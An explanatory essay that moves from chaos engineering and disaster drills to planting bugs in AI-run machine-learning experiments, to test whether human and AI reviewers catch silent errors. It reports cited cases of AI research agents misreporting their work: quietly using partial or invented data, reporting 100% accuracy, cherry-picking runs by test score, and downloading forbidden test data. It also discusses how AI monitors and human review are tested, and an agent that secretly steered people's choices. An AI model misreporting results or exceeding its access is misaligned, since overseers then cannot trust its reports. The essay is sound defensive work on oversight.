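At Netflix, a program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines, the rented computers that run the company's services. It was meant to make engineers design services that survive the loss of a machine, and *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that they came to do so routinely. The program runs only during working hours so that engineers can respond quickly if a service fails. Once a month, Netflix also rehearsed the loss of a whole region of Amazon's data centres. Its engineers could not switch off a region, so they redirected customers to other regions as if one had failed.

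Basiri and colleagues, who worked at Netflix, use the name *chaos engineering* for experiments of this kind. An experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a measurement that shows whether the system is working normally. Netflix counts how many videos customers start per second, which rises and falls predictably over the day.
2. Predict that this measurement will stay normal despite a particular fault.
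3. Inject the fault for one group of customers and leave a similar group alone. It should be something that could really happen, such as a stopped server or a delay between two services.
4. Compare the two groups.

Engineers should also decide in advance how much harm they will accept. The fault-injection tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supports "stop conditions", which end an experiment when a chosen measurement reaches a set threshold.

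Basiri and colleagues give the example of the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should start from the beginning and people should still watch them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group with the fault and the group without it each normally start about 1,000 videos a minute, and that the experiment is planned to last 30 minutes. The engineers agree to stop early if the group with the fault is at least 100 starts behind the other group for two minutes in a row.

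If the fault is harmless and viewers act independently, chance will put the group that far behind in about 1.3% of minutes. Stopping after a single bad minute would end about a third of harmless experiments, but requiring two in a row ends only about 0.5% of them. If the fault prevents a fifth of the starts, the rule will end the experiment after two minutes about 98% of the time, with roughly 400 starts lost. A fault that prevents 3% of starts will seldom trigger the rule. But over the full 30 minutes it will leave the group about 900 starts behind, nearly four times the typical difference due to chance, so the engineers will probably discover it in the final comparison.

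Netflix's engineers also watch more detailed measurements, such as delays within individual services. They may end an experiment because of these even if customers are still starting as many videos as usual.

### Tests of software and tests of people

The experiment with the viewing service goes best if nobody notices it. In that case no engineer has to act, so the experiment doesn't test how well the staff would respond. To test people, organisers need a fault that the software cannot handle alone, so that someone has to notice it, work out the cause and restore the service.

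Companies have automated much of the software testing. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* reports that Google once considered some tests too risky to run, but fixed the weaknesses so thoroughly that the tests now run automatically and attract little interest. *ChaosEater* (2025) describes a system in which language models plan and run fault-injection experiments.

Automation is also taking over the diagnosis of real faults. *DrP* (2025) describes a system at Meta that investigates alerts. In three simulated investigations, it reduced the on-call engineer's work from between 4 and 20 steps to one, reading the result. This saves time and lets junior engineers handle complicated cases. By Bainbridge's argument, it also takes away the practice they would need when the automated diagnosis is wrong. Exercises for people may therefore become more important as everyday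 faults require less from them.

### Game days and Google's disaster exercises

A *game day* is a planned exercise in which organisers inject a large fault into important systems and staff respond to it. Jesse Robbins developed the idea at Amazon, drawing on his experience as a firefighter. USENIX's *GameDay* reports a talk in which he compared the two jobs.

Google's version is called DiRT, for disaster recovery testing. Engineers responsible for keeping Google's services running started it in 2006 with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, describes in *Weathering the Unexpected* how it grew into an annual event that occupies hundreds of staff for several days. The organisers break live systems. They also bar key experts and managers from taking part, to find out whether everyone else can manage without them.

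In one exercise, the organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by taking down a data centre. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters too. The outage also locked most teams out of their workstations because it affected the systems that check people's identity. Teams in other countries were supposed to take over urgent work, but the system needed to redirect alerts to them was also down.

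Other problems were in communication and procedure. Google had written an emergency communications plan, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40 callers. During a simulated power cut, a data centre needed a large amount of diesel for its generators. Nobody there knew where the emergency spending procedure was, so the staff found an employee who offered to put a six-digit sum on his own credit card.

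Smaller exercises can prepare people for their first shift on call. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* recommends that trainees repair realistic but contained faults with the real monitoring tools, and that groups talk through imaginary disasters. These discussions take few resources and can show whether people know what they would do, but they are unlikely to reveal problems such as a conference line that can't hold enough callers.

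### What the organisers record

In a talk on Google's methods, Ward (2023), in *Large Scale Incident Management at Google*, divides an outage into the time to detect it and the time to mitigate it, which means ending the harm to users even if the underlying fault remains. An organiser can learn more by splitting the second period into diagnosis and repair, as in this invented exercise:

| Time | Event | Measure |
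|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The organiser slows down a database | |
| 10:08 | An engineer responds to an alert | 8 minutes to notice |
| 10:35 | The team identifies the database as the cause | 27 minutes to diagnose |
| 10:47 | The team switches to a spare and service recovers | 12 minutes to repair |

Faster alerts could save this team at most 8 of the 47 minutes, so the team would gain more from practising diagnosis. The exercise's organiser knows exactly when the fault began and what it was, whereas after a real outage someone has to reconstruct both. The notes should also list missing instructions, people who lacked access to a system they needed, and wrong turns in the diagnosis.

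Some companies set targets for real incidents. According to its *Incident Metrics*, the software company GitLab aims to mitigate more than 80% of its serious incidents within 30 minutes and to detect more than 80% of them itself. The second target matters because a company can repair faults quickly and still depend on its customers to notice them.

Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* used simulations to show that average repair times are a poor way to judge progress. A few very long incidents can dominate the average. Suppose nine repairs take 260 minutes in total and a tenth takes 240. The average is 50 minutes, but without the tenth it would be 29, so a team could seem to have improved by 42% just because it had no very difficult incidents in the latest quarter.

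Duration also doesn't measure how hard the problem was. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022), which draws on 1,856 public incident reports from 610 organisations, recommends recording how many people and tools each response involved, and studying near misses. In exercises, unlike in real incidents, organisers can give several teams the same fault and compare their times fairly.

### Do exercises make people better at responding?

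Most of the evidence on chaos engineering comes from people who practise it or sell tools for it. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 articles by practitioners, 32 of them from tool vendors' websites. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 96 academic and other sources. The most common kind of academic paper proposed a new tool or technique, and little empirical research examined how teams acquire the skills they need.

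Google's accounts are good evidence that exercises expose faulty systems and procedures, since the organisers describe specific problems and found that some were gone when they tested again. The accounts are weaker evidence about people's skill, because the number who found the emergency plan may have risen from one to more than 100 only because the first exercise had made the plan well known. John Allspaw, who ran game days at the online marketplace Etsy, argued on his blog Kitchen Soap (2011) that such drills don't really put people under the mental load of troubleshooting real failures.

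The most informative study of exercises followed by a real emergency comes from medicine. In March 2017, health workers in Manchester took part in two exercises on treating mass casualties. One was a discussion; in the other, staff acted out their response to a simulated attack in real time. Two months later, a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, including 79 who had responded to the Arena bombing. Thirty-six of the 86 had taken part in an exercise beforehand.

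Those 36 rated their own training about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the others did. But they did not rate their performance reliably higher, and they were about as likely as the others to say their main role had been clear (92% compared with 90%). The acted exercise seemed more useful than the discussion. 24 of the 28 people who attended the acted exercise said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who attended the discussion.

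Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them strong objective evidence that the exercises improved the response, because the study relied on people's own accounts and didn't randomly assign them to the exercises. Still, some accounts are specific. One person said that learning in the exercise to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries had changed their decisions on the night. The lack of a difference in self-rated performance doesn't rule out a benefit, because people who had missed the exercises still followed a plan that the exercises had tested and worked beside colleagues who had attended.

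Research on tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency, has similar gaps. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) found 418 papers on them in one database but only two relevant analyses of data from participants. The first, on 33 experts, linked better performance to lower stress but did not measure learning. In the second, people learned more about fire safety from a board game than from a drill, but the study measured learning with a knowledge test, and the game was not a standard tabletop exercise. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* describes a better design, in which researchers tested participants' knowledge before and after training and scored their skills against a checklist during a disaster exercise. The participants became better prepared, though the study does not show how they would perform in a real disaster.

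For a more convincing trial, a large software company could randomly choose half of its on-call teams for monthly game days. After six months, it could inject the same unfamiliar fault into every team's service and compare how long each team took to notice, diagnose and repair it.

### Limiting the damage

Google's exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company revenue. The safeguards engineers have developed in response are also useful for planted errors, though there is little evidence on training.

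Organisers should first limit how far a fault can spread. Netflix can make a service fail for selected customers only. The *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a public statement of the method, makes engineers responsible for minimising and containing the harm. Fossati and colleagues note that this rule came after the original principles. An organiser who plants errors can put them in a separate copy of the work, or in work that nobody can release without the organiser's approval.

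The second safeguard is a plan for reversing the fault. Google requires one for every test, and experts from several teams review each test. Owotogbe and colleagues list untested safety features as a common bad practice, citing 27 sources. Reversing a fault can also cause problems. In one Google exercise, the organisers disabled the system that sends alerts to engineers. When they restored it, thousands of delayed alerts arrived at once, with no way to tell the real ones from those caused by the test. Someone removing a planted error could likewise undo a colleague's later correction, so organisers should rehearse the removal and check the result, especially since a planted bug may escape into finished work.

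Someone also needs the authority to stop the exercise. Google staffs a command centre that monitors all the tests and steps in when one goes wrong. For a small programme, one named person may be enough if they know where every error is and are not being tested. Participants must be able to reach that person even if the exercise has disabled their usual tools.

Afterwards, the organisers should write down what they injected, what people did, what went wrong and who will fix it. Ward says writing such a report should not be a punishment, because people have to feel safe describing their own mistakes. Repeating the test later shows whether the fixes worked.

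Google also exempts services that it already knows would fail a test, since nobody would learn anything from another outage. Similarly, if reviewers lack the data they need to find a certain kind of error, the organisation should give them access to it before planting errors of that kind.

### Outages are easier to notice than wrong results

When a video service stops working, alerts go off and customers complain, so a game day mostly tests diagnosis and repair. A wrong result in a report may cause no alert or complaint. For example, if a programmer accidentally trains a model on the test questions, its score goes up, and colleagues may mistake this for an improvement.

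Running systems can have silent faults too. Nash recounts an incident at GitLab in 2019, when an engineer noticed that a database server used for testing could not reconnect after a restart because a security certificate had expired. Existing connections still worked, so the website stayed up, but any interruption could have made servers throughout the system reject new connections. An exercise that begins with an alert would not test whether anyone notices a fault like this, but an organiser could test it by making a service return yesterday's figures without triggering an alert.

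Silent errors also make response times misleading, because an error that is never found has no response time. Suppose one team finds 4 of 10 planted errors after an average of one day, and another finds 9 of 10 after an average of three days. The first team looks faster, but its average leaves out the six errors it missed. Organisers should set a deadline and report the share of errors found by then, along with the times.

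The organiser needs to schedule the error's removal for a fixed time before anyone uses the work. A rule that stops the test when harm becomes visible will not work, because someone may rely on a wrong result without any measurement changing.

After a silent error is found, someone has to decide whether to halt the work, trace which other results depend on the error, and warn the people who have used them. An organisation can test these steps separately from detection by telling a team that a particular result is wrong and timing how long it takes to find everything affected. This lets the organisation practise the response even if its reviewers would have missed the error.

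## Building bugs for reviews of AI-run machine-learning experiments

To test whether reviewers notice silent errors in an AI-run experiment, organisers need to plant errors that change the result, could be found by a reviewer, and look like the agent's own mistakes. Most machine-learning experiments train a model on one set of examples, the training set, and measure how well it does on another, the test set. When an AI agent runs the experiment, it writes the code, starts the runs and drafts a report. The reviewer gets the report, and perhaps also the code and the logs of each run.

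### Seven kinds of error

The examples in the table are invented. A baseline is an older or simpler method that the new one has to beat.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage between training and test data | Some test questions are also in the training set, so the model can memorise their answers. |
| Flipped sign | The script subtracts the new method's accuracy from the baseline's, so a loss looks like a gain. |
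| Metric computed on the wrong subset | The script skips 300 questions that the model failed to answer, and the report gives the accuracy on the other 1,700 as if it covered all 2,000. |
| Unsuitable statistical test | The script treats five runs on the same 1,000 questions as 5,000 independent results, so a small difference looks certain. |
| Selective reporting of runs | The agent trains 12 versions and reports only the one with the best test score. |
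| Under-tuned baseline | The agent tries 30 settings for the new method but only the default setting for the baseline. |
| Report that does not match its log | The report describes an average of three runs, but two of them crashed. |

AI agents make several of these errors without being told to. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can carry out a whole research project and write the paper. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it would be new to the systems.

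To look for leakage, they mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on those, so an accuracy well above 80% or 70% would be suspicious. In 40 runs they found no sign that either system had trained on test data, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and in three of those it reported an accuracy of 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, and neither paper mentioned it. Using the wrong subset and writing reports that don't match the logs are therefore errors that occur naturally, at least in these systems.

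AI systems can also report results selectively. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by scores on the training data and on validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing between versions. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the lowest-ranked experiment to report or develop further. Afterwards it picked that experiment 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score is a mistake because the best score is partly luck. If 12 versions all had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent mistakes on 1,000 questions, the best of them would score about 72.4% on average.

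The study did not cover baseline tuning, flipped signs or unsuitable statistical tests, but it found a bias related to baseline tuning. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each available dataset, 47% of the datasets it chose were from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it could not. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, which newer models have long overtaken, so organisations should revise the list as they find mistakes in their own agents' work.

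### Planting a leak, step by step

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Start from a run that someone has verified.
2. Plant one bug.
3. Rerun the experiment to see whether the conclusion changes.
4. Confirm that a reviewer could find the bug with the materials provided.
5. Remove traces of the planting.
6. Have a second person solve it.
7. Keep the verified run as a matched clean version.

Suppose an agent is testing whether extra training emails from an old archive improve the accuracy of a program that sorts customers' emails by topic. The agent has 8,000 training emails and 2,000 test emails. Without the archive, the program sorts 78.0% of the test emails correctly. The archive holds 3,000 emails, but 200 are already in the training set and 500 are in the test set. The agent's script removes these 700 duplicates and adds the other 2,300 emails to the training set. Accuracy is then 77.6%,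 so the archive doesn't help.

The organiser first asks a colleague to rerun the code and check the report against the logs, because finished work usually contains errors. If the organiser overlooks one of these natural errors and a reviewer finds it, the organiser may wrongly count it as a false alarm. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published machine-learning papers, and it reported at least one objective mistake in 99.2% of them. People examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 83%.

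The organiser plants the leak by changing the script to compare the archive only with the training set. The script still removes 200 duplicates, but it now adds the 500 test emails to the training data. An agent could easily make this mistake, and the report's description of duplicate removal can be the same in both versions. The organiser records the file, the line and the original code. As with journal manuscripts, planting only one bug per copy makes a miss easier to interpret.

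Rerunning the whole experiment gives these results:

| | Verified run | Run with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Archive emails removed as duplicates | 700 | 200 |
| Test emails in the training data | 0 | 500 |
| Accuracy on those 500 test emails | 77.6% | 98.0% |
| Accuracy on the other 1,500 test emails | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 77.6% | 82.7% |
| Change from 78.0% without the archive | −0.4 points | +4.7 points |

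The conclusion has changed from "the archive doesn't help" to "the archive helps a lot". If it had stayed the same, a reviewer could reasonably have decided the bug wasn't worth reporting. A gain of 4.7 points on 2,000 test emails is also too large to attribute to chance.

The new run also produces its own logs and charts, which agree with the faulty code. Luo and colleagues planted leaks in existing projects by changing the code and editing the logs to match. That is quicker, but an editor can easily miss a number that should also have changed.

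Some planted bugs should hide a real improvement, and some clean runs should contain a real improvement. If every bug made a failed experiment look successful, reviewers would learn to distrust all good results.

Next, the organiser checks that reviewers will have the materials they need to find the bug. Luo and colleagues gave an AI checker 200 projects, half of them with a leak. When it had only the papers, it reported a leak in 47% of the leaky projects and 56% of the sound ones, which is no better than guessing. When it also had the code and logs, the figures were 83% and 22%, a d′ of about 1.7. Across all four kinds of error they studied, adding the code and logs raised the checker's accuracy from 51% to 74%.

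Reviewers can't find the email leak from the report alone either. A reviewer with the code can see that the script never compares the archive with the test set, and a reviewer with the two lists of email numbers can count the 500 that appear in both. The organiser writes out these steps and tries them with exactly the files that reviewers will get.

The faulty copy may contain traces that give the test away, like the artifacts in airport X-ray images. An old chart showing 77.6% might still be in the results folder, or the changed script might have a later date than every other file. To check for traces, the organiser can show a colleague ten pairs of faulty and clean runs and ask them to pick the faulty run in each pair using only file names, dates and formatting. Someone guessing would get nine or ten right about 1% of the time, so a score that high is strong evidence that traces remain.

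A second person then tries to solve the exercise, knowing that there is a bug but not what it is. Suppose they find the leak after 50 minutes and also notice that the report describes three runs when the log contains two. This mismatch is a natural error that the first check missed, so the organiser corrects it in both versions. If they don't find the leak, the organiser shows them the answer and asks whether it is really an error and whether the files were enough to find it.

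A bug may still be possible to find after one attempt has missed it. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 plant errors in papers and kept only those that a fresh copy of GPT-5 failed to find. On a later attempt, GPT-5 found 31% of these errors, although the scoring was somewhat more lenient. Researchers also judged 58 of the planted errors and found 57 valid, while the other was impossible to identify from the paper alone.

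Finally, the organiser keeps the verified run and gives it to other reviewers. No reviewer should see both versions, because the difference would reveal the bug. If a reviewer reports leaked emails in the clean version, that is a false alarm, because the organiser has counted them and found none.

Other complaints about clean work are harder to judge. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used panels of three AI judges to score reviews of scientific papers. The judges' verdicts had correlations of at least 0.90 when they decided whether a review had found a planted error, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether a general complaint about a clean copy was wrong. A matched pair avoids much of this difficulty, because the organiser can count how often reviewers report the same specific error in each version.

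### Making errors hard enough

People who plant errors tend to make them too easy at first. Litvak listed 62 kinds of error in psychology papers and planted a first set, but AI models found nearly all of the planted errors at once. Deleting information worked better than adding mistakes. Litvak removed a required statistical transformation from one paper and deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure from another.

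Several AI systems reviewed the final 100 errors and together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether they had, but nothing in the remaining text looks wrong. The missing comparison in the email script is also an omission, so it might be harder to spot than its single line of code suggests.

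Xi and colleagues filtered out easy errors. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list the main claims of 623 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference. The models then planted errors that would undermine those claims, changing several passages where necessary to keep the paper consistent. A fresh copy of the same model judged whether each error was too easy and then tried to find it, and the researchers discarded errors that failed either check. Some of the remaining papers would not compile into a readable document. In the end, only 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 were left.

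The best AI reviewer, GPT-5, located 39% of the errors in the final collection when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper, and 19% when it could name three. These rates are low partly because the filter had removed the errors AI found easily. They don't show how many errors GPT-5 would find in an ordinary paper, and they can't be compared directly with the 71 out of 100 that Litvak's best system found. An organiser who uses a similar filter for human reviewers will also get a low hit rate, whatever the reviewers' skill. Filtering is still useful in drills because it identifies errors that an AI monitor would miss and people would have to catch. People have also missed many flaws planted in research code, even with AI help.

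Instead of keeping only hard errors, an organiser can deliberately vary the difficulty. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Each paper had one clean copy and three faulty ones, and almost every faulty copy contained four errors, one each in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general text. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once at each of three levels:

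- A *subtle* error changed a ratio from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the rest of the paper.
- A *clear* error changed −1.5 to −5.1 in the abstract.
- A *blatant* error described 40% of a group as unacceptable and the other 75% as acceptable.

AI reviewers generally found more of the errors at the higher levels, and the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. A builder can use such a scale to see at which level a reviewer starts to miss errors, instead of relying on a single average that depends on the mix of levels.

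This scale combines how hard an error is to notice with how much it matters, however. One of the subtle errors was "affect" instead of "effect", which a reviewer might see and not bother to report. For experiments, an organiser can keep the two apart by first requiring every bug to change the conclusion and then varying how obvious it is. In the email experiment, this means changing how many of the test emails are in the archive:

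| Test emails leaked | Reported accuracy | Apparent gain from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 78.0% | none |
| 300 | 80.7% | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 82.7% | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | 9.8 points |
| 2,000 | 98.0% | 20.0 points |

With 40 leaked emails, the archive still seems useless, so the bug isn't worth planting. About 300 are enough to produce a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. With 2,000, the result is so good that a reviewer might suspect a leak before opening the code.

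Zubeldia and colleagues also checked whether errors in the same copy affected each other's detection. The chance of finding an error did not measurably depend on how severe the others were. But no copy had only one error, so the presence of other errors could still matter. And since human reviewers sometimes stop early, this result from AI reviewers is a weak reason to put several bugs in one experiment.

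Their clean copies showed which complaints deserved the most doubt, which an organiser could not learn from faulty copies alone. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints about clean papers were clearly wrong. But among the stronger systems, 67% of complaints about mathematics in the clean machine-learning papers were wrong, compared with 3% of general complaints.

### Runnable bugs for programming students

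Software can plant bugs automatically if it can also test them. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a first programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described in plain language what a program should do, and the AI model GPT-4o-mini wrote the code. The system then ran the code on tests hidden from the students. If the code failed, it already had a natural bug, so students received it unchanged.

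If the code passed, the system asked the same model for five faulty versions and gave the student the first one that compiled but failed a test. In one case, a program that should have counted the negative numbers in a list added 2 for each of them instead of 1. In another, a loop started one position beyond the end of the list. At about 7% of the steps in students' work, all five versions were unusable and the student got correct code.

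In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), AI both plants and repairs bugs. The instructions similarly require the faulty program to be valid Python, fail at least one test and keep roughly the same structure. A machine-learning experiment often has no such test, so an agent could instead propose bugs, rerun the experiment with each one, and keep those that change the conclusion. Someone would still have to check that the remaining bugs can be found and are clearly errors.

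Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 attempts at programming tasks by 917 students. When the first code in an attempt contained a planted bug, the student's next action succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 51% for a natural bug. An action succeeded if the student repaired the code or wrote a new description from which the AI produced correct code. Students were more likely to edit the code themselves after a planted bug (68%, compared with 45% after a natural bug) and more likely to rewrite their description after a natural one.

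In the questionnaire afterwards, about half of the students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix. Many wrote that the exercise had helped them understand code and practise debugging. But the study had no control group and did not measure learning, so it can't show whether these students became better at finding bugs than they would have with ordinary exercises.

The exercise also differs from review because the system alerted students when their code failed a test, so they knew there was a bug and only had to find and fix it. A reviewer of an experiment usually sees a report that looks fine and has to decide whether anything is wrong. To train that skill, an organiser should include clean runs and avoid showing reviewers a failed test.

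### Do AI-written bugs resemble AI's natural errors?

The gap between 90% and 51% isn't a fair measure of how much easier planted bugs are than natural ones, and Pădurean and colleagues don't treat it as one. The system planted bugs only in code that was otherwise correct, while many natural bugs arose because a student had described the task badly, so the whole program did the wrong thing. The gap does show that this way of planting produces small, local faults. When students edited the code, their typical edit was about a sixth as large for a planted bug as for a natural one.

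Natural errors in AI-run experiments can also affect much more than one line of code. For one of Agent Laboratory's undisclosed changes to the data, the logged reason was faster training or prototyping. A reviewer can find a wrong loop limit by reading the code, but has to compare the plan, the code and the report to notice that the agent used made-up data. If planting errors helps as narrowly as it did in Becker and colleagues' letter searches, practice with small coding mistakes may do little to help reviewers detect such shortcuts.

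Nobody has yet made a good direct comparison. For *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models add 8,808 bugs to programs from coding competitions, some of which already contained bugs made by people. They acknowledge that the AI's natural bugs would have been more realistic, but these are hard to collect because there are few records of which code an AI wrote. They told the models to add only one bug per program and not to change comments or formatting. But they automatically checked only whether the code compiled, so some of the planted changes may never cause a wrong answer.

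Results from Luo and colleagues are weak evidence that planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. Given the code and logs, their AI checker judged 80% of the projects correctly in the leakage test, where they had planted the errors by hand. It judged only 70% correctly in the test for selective reporting, where the errors seem to have been natural. The two tests involved different kinds of error, so the gap may have nothing to do with whether the errors were planted.

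How closely planted errors resemble natural ones matters most when an organisation uses them to estimate how many natural errors remain. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, six to a copy, and their AI checker found 60% of them. The checker also reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per published paper. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the reported mistakes they checked, and if that rate applies to all papers, about 3.9 of the 4.7 were real. The average paper would then contain about 6.5 mistakes if the checker is as likely to find a natural mistake as a planted one, and about 13 if it is half as likely.

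The same study gives a rough idea of which mistakes are common in published papers. The checker classed 54% of the mistakes it found as errors in mathematics and 31% as errors in the text, with the rest in tables, figures and cross-references. People wrote most of these papers, so an agent's mistakes may be distributed differently. Human reviewers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially important, so a drill that copied this mix would mostly test reviewers on minor errors.

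The surest way to get realistic errors is to reuse natural ones. When someone finds a serious mistake in an agent's experiment, the organisation can keep the faulty run, then correct a copy and rerun it. This gives a matched pair, one run with the agent's own error and one without it. Basili and Selby did something similar when they put the original programmers' mistakes back into a database program. A collection built this way will lack the mistakes that nobody has found. To find more of them, an organisation could give agents small computing budgets, which may encourage shortcuts, and then have experts check the results much more thoroughly than usual.

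With even a small collection of natural bugs, the organisation could test whether AI-written bugs are a good substitute by giving reviewers both, matched by kind, and comparing the hit rates. Suppose reviewers find the AI-written bug in 75 of 100 reviews and the natural one in 60 of 100. If the reviews are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 28 percentage points. The organisation would know that its AI-written bugs are probably too easy, but it would need several hundred more reviews to know by how much.

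## Running drills for reviewers of AI-run experiments

Once an organisation has a stock of bugs to plant, it has to decide which reviewers get them, how often, and what happens when someone misses one. Hardly anyone has run such drills with people who review AI agents' research, so an organiser has to work from proposals, a few small studies and some arithmetic.

### What companies test now

Anthropic and OpenAI have let Apollo Research, a safety organisation, test their automated monitors by inserting failures of varying severity into records of real agents' work to see which ones the monitors would miss. Nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

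These people see very little of what agents do. At Anthropic, monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts (records of an agent's session), or about 100,000 a week. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. This is at most 0.0001%, far below the 0.01% that Pistillo and colleagues give as an upper limit for leading companies. Their estimate counts only dedicated safety review on the company's most-used internal platform, so it would leave out a researcher who reads an agent's report before relying on it.

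Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. This is the right figure for judging a company's whole defence, but it is a poor measure of the reviewers. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. Its monitors flag 160, an automated filter passes 80 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 60. The whole process has missed 140 flaws, or 70%. But the reviewers recognised three-quarters of the flaws they saw, and if they had recognised them all, the overall miss rate would still have been 60%. The company therefore needs to record how many flaws each stage misses. It also has to put some flaws directly into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers read 50 randomly chosen transcripts out of 100,000 flagged ones, a flagged flaw would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being read.

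The proposal also covers managers who approve major decisions, such as starting a large training run. Companies would give them some deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and report how many the managers override. Such a test needs sound proposals too. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly told to favour.

The closest published test of people reviewing AI-run research had only eight reviewers. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, had their AI research system write a paper about predicting the effects of mutations on proteins, then changed the paper so that it misreported what was in the code or logs. Each reviewer had an hour to find the errors. Four of them had the paper and the code, and found one planted error in total. The other four also had the project's saved records and an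 AI "audit agent" that could search those records and answer questions. They found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

With four people per group, the size of this gap is very uncertain, and it could come from the extra records, the AI helper or both. Queen and colleagues also had no sound paper on which to measure false alarms. Only 1 of the 21 problems the first group reported matched a planted error, compared with 14 of 33 in the second group, but some of the others may have been errors that nobody planted. The project contained at least one such error. An audit agent found that the research system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid.

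### Fourteen planted bugs a year

A reviewer who checks ten experiments a week for 48 weeks a year does 480 reviews. If 3% of the experiments contain a planted bug, the reviewer sees about 14 planted bugs a year. The reviewer would need more than six years to see 93, the number of fictional items that airport screeners needed for a reliability of 0.7. By then the agents, their typical mistakes and probably the reviewer's job would have changed.

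An organiser can get more results by pooling reviewers, planting bugs more often or running a separate test. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers find 60% of the bugs.

| Plan | Planted bugs in a year | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, bugs in 3% of live reviews | 14 | 35% to 81% |
| 20 reviewers pooled, bugs in 3% of live reviews | 288 | 54% to 65% |
| One reviewer, bugs in 19% of live reviews | 93 | 50% to 69% |
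| One reviewer, separate test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases | 100 | 50% to 69% |

Pooling gives a useful figure for the team without extra reviewing, but it doesn't show which reviewers need help. The interval in the table is also based on 288 different bugs. If every bug goes to four reviewers, the organiser has to build only 72. If results on the same bug had a correlation of 0.2, the 288 results would be as informative as about 180 independent ones. The interval would widen only to about 53% to 67%, so sharing bugs between reviewers is worthwhile. Small teams would collect fewer results. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week, like the one at Anthropic, would see only 78 planted flaws a year if 3% of the transcripts contained one.

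Planting errors in 19% of reviews gives each reviewer a score and much more practice. This rate is also within the 16% to 44% range in which laboratory studies found that people detect more targets. But almost two of a reviewer's ten weekly reviews would be drills, which few organisations will accept all year. They might do it for a month, or for new reviewers.

A separate test gives every reviewer the same bugs and includes clean cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) argues for a balanced set of defective and clean items when testing automated graders. In its example, 100 items drawn in their natural proportions include only two defective ones, so a single miss changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

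Cases without errors matter just as much, because they show how often reviewers flag correct work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test in which AI reviewers found almost every flaw planted in statistical scripts but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts.

Results from a balanced test, in which half the items contain errors, need converting before anyone applies them to daily work, where errors are rarer. In a test of 100 items with errors and 100 without, a reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would make 65 reports, 60 of them right. In 1,000 live reviews with errors in 3%, the same reviewer would find 18 errors and raise about 48 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the reports would be right.

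The main drawback is time. Reviewing 200 full experiments at ten a week would take 20 weeks. Organisers can use shorter cases, such as one script with its results and part of the log, but 200 of those at 15 minutes each still take 50 hours. A sensible programme would therefore plant a few bugs in live work to give reviewers practice and measure the team's hit rate, and spread a test of short cases over the year to score each reviewer.

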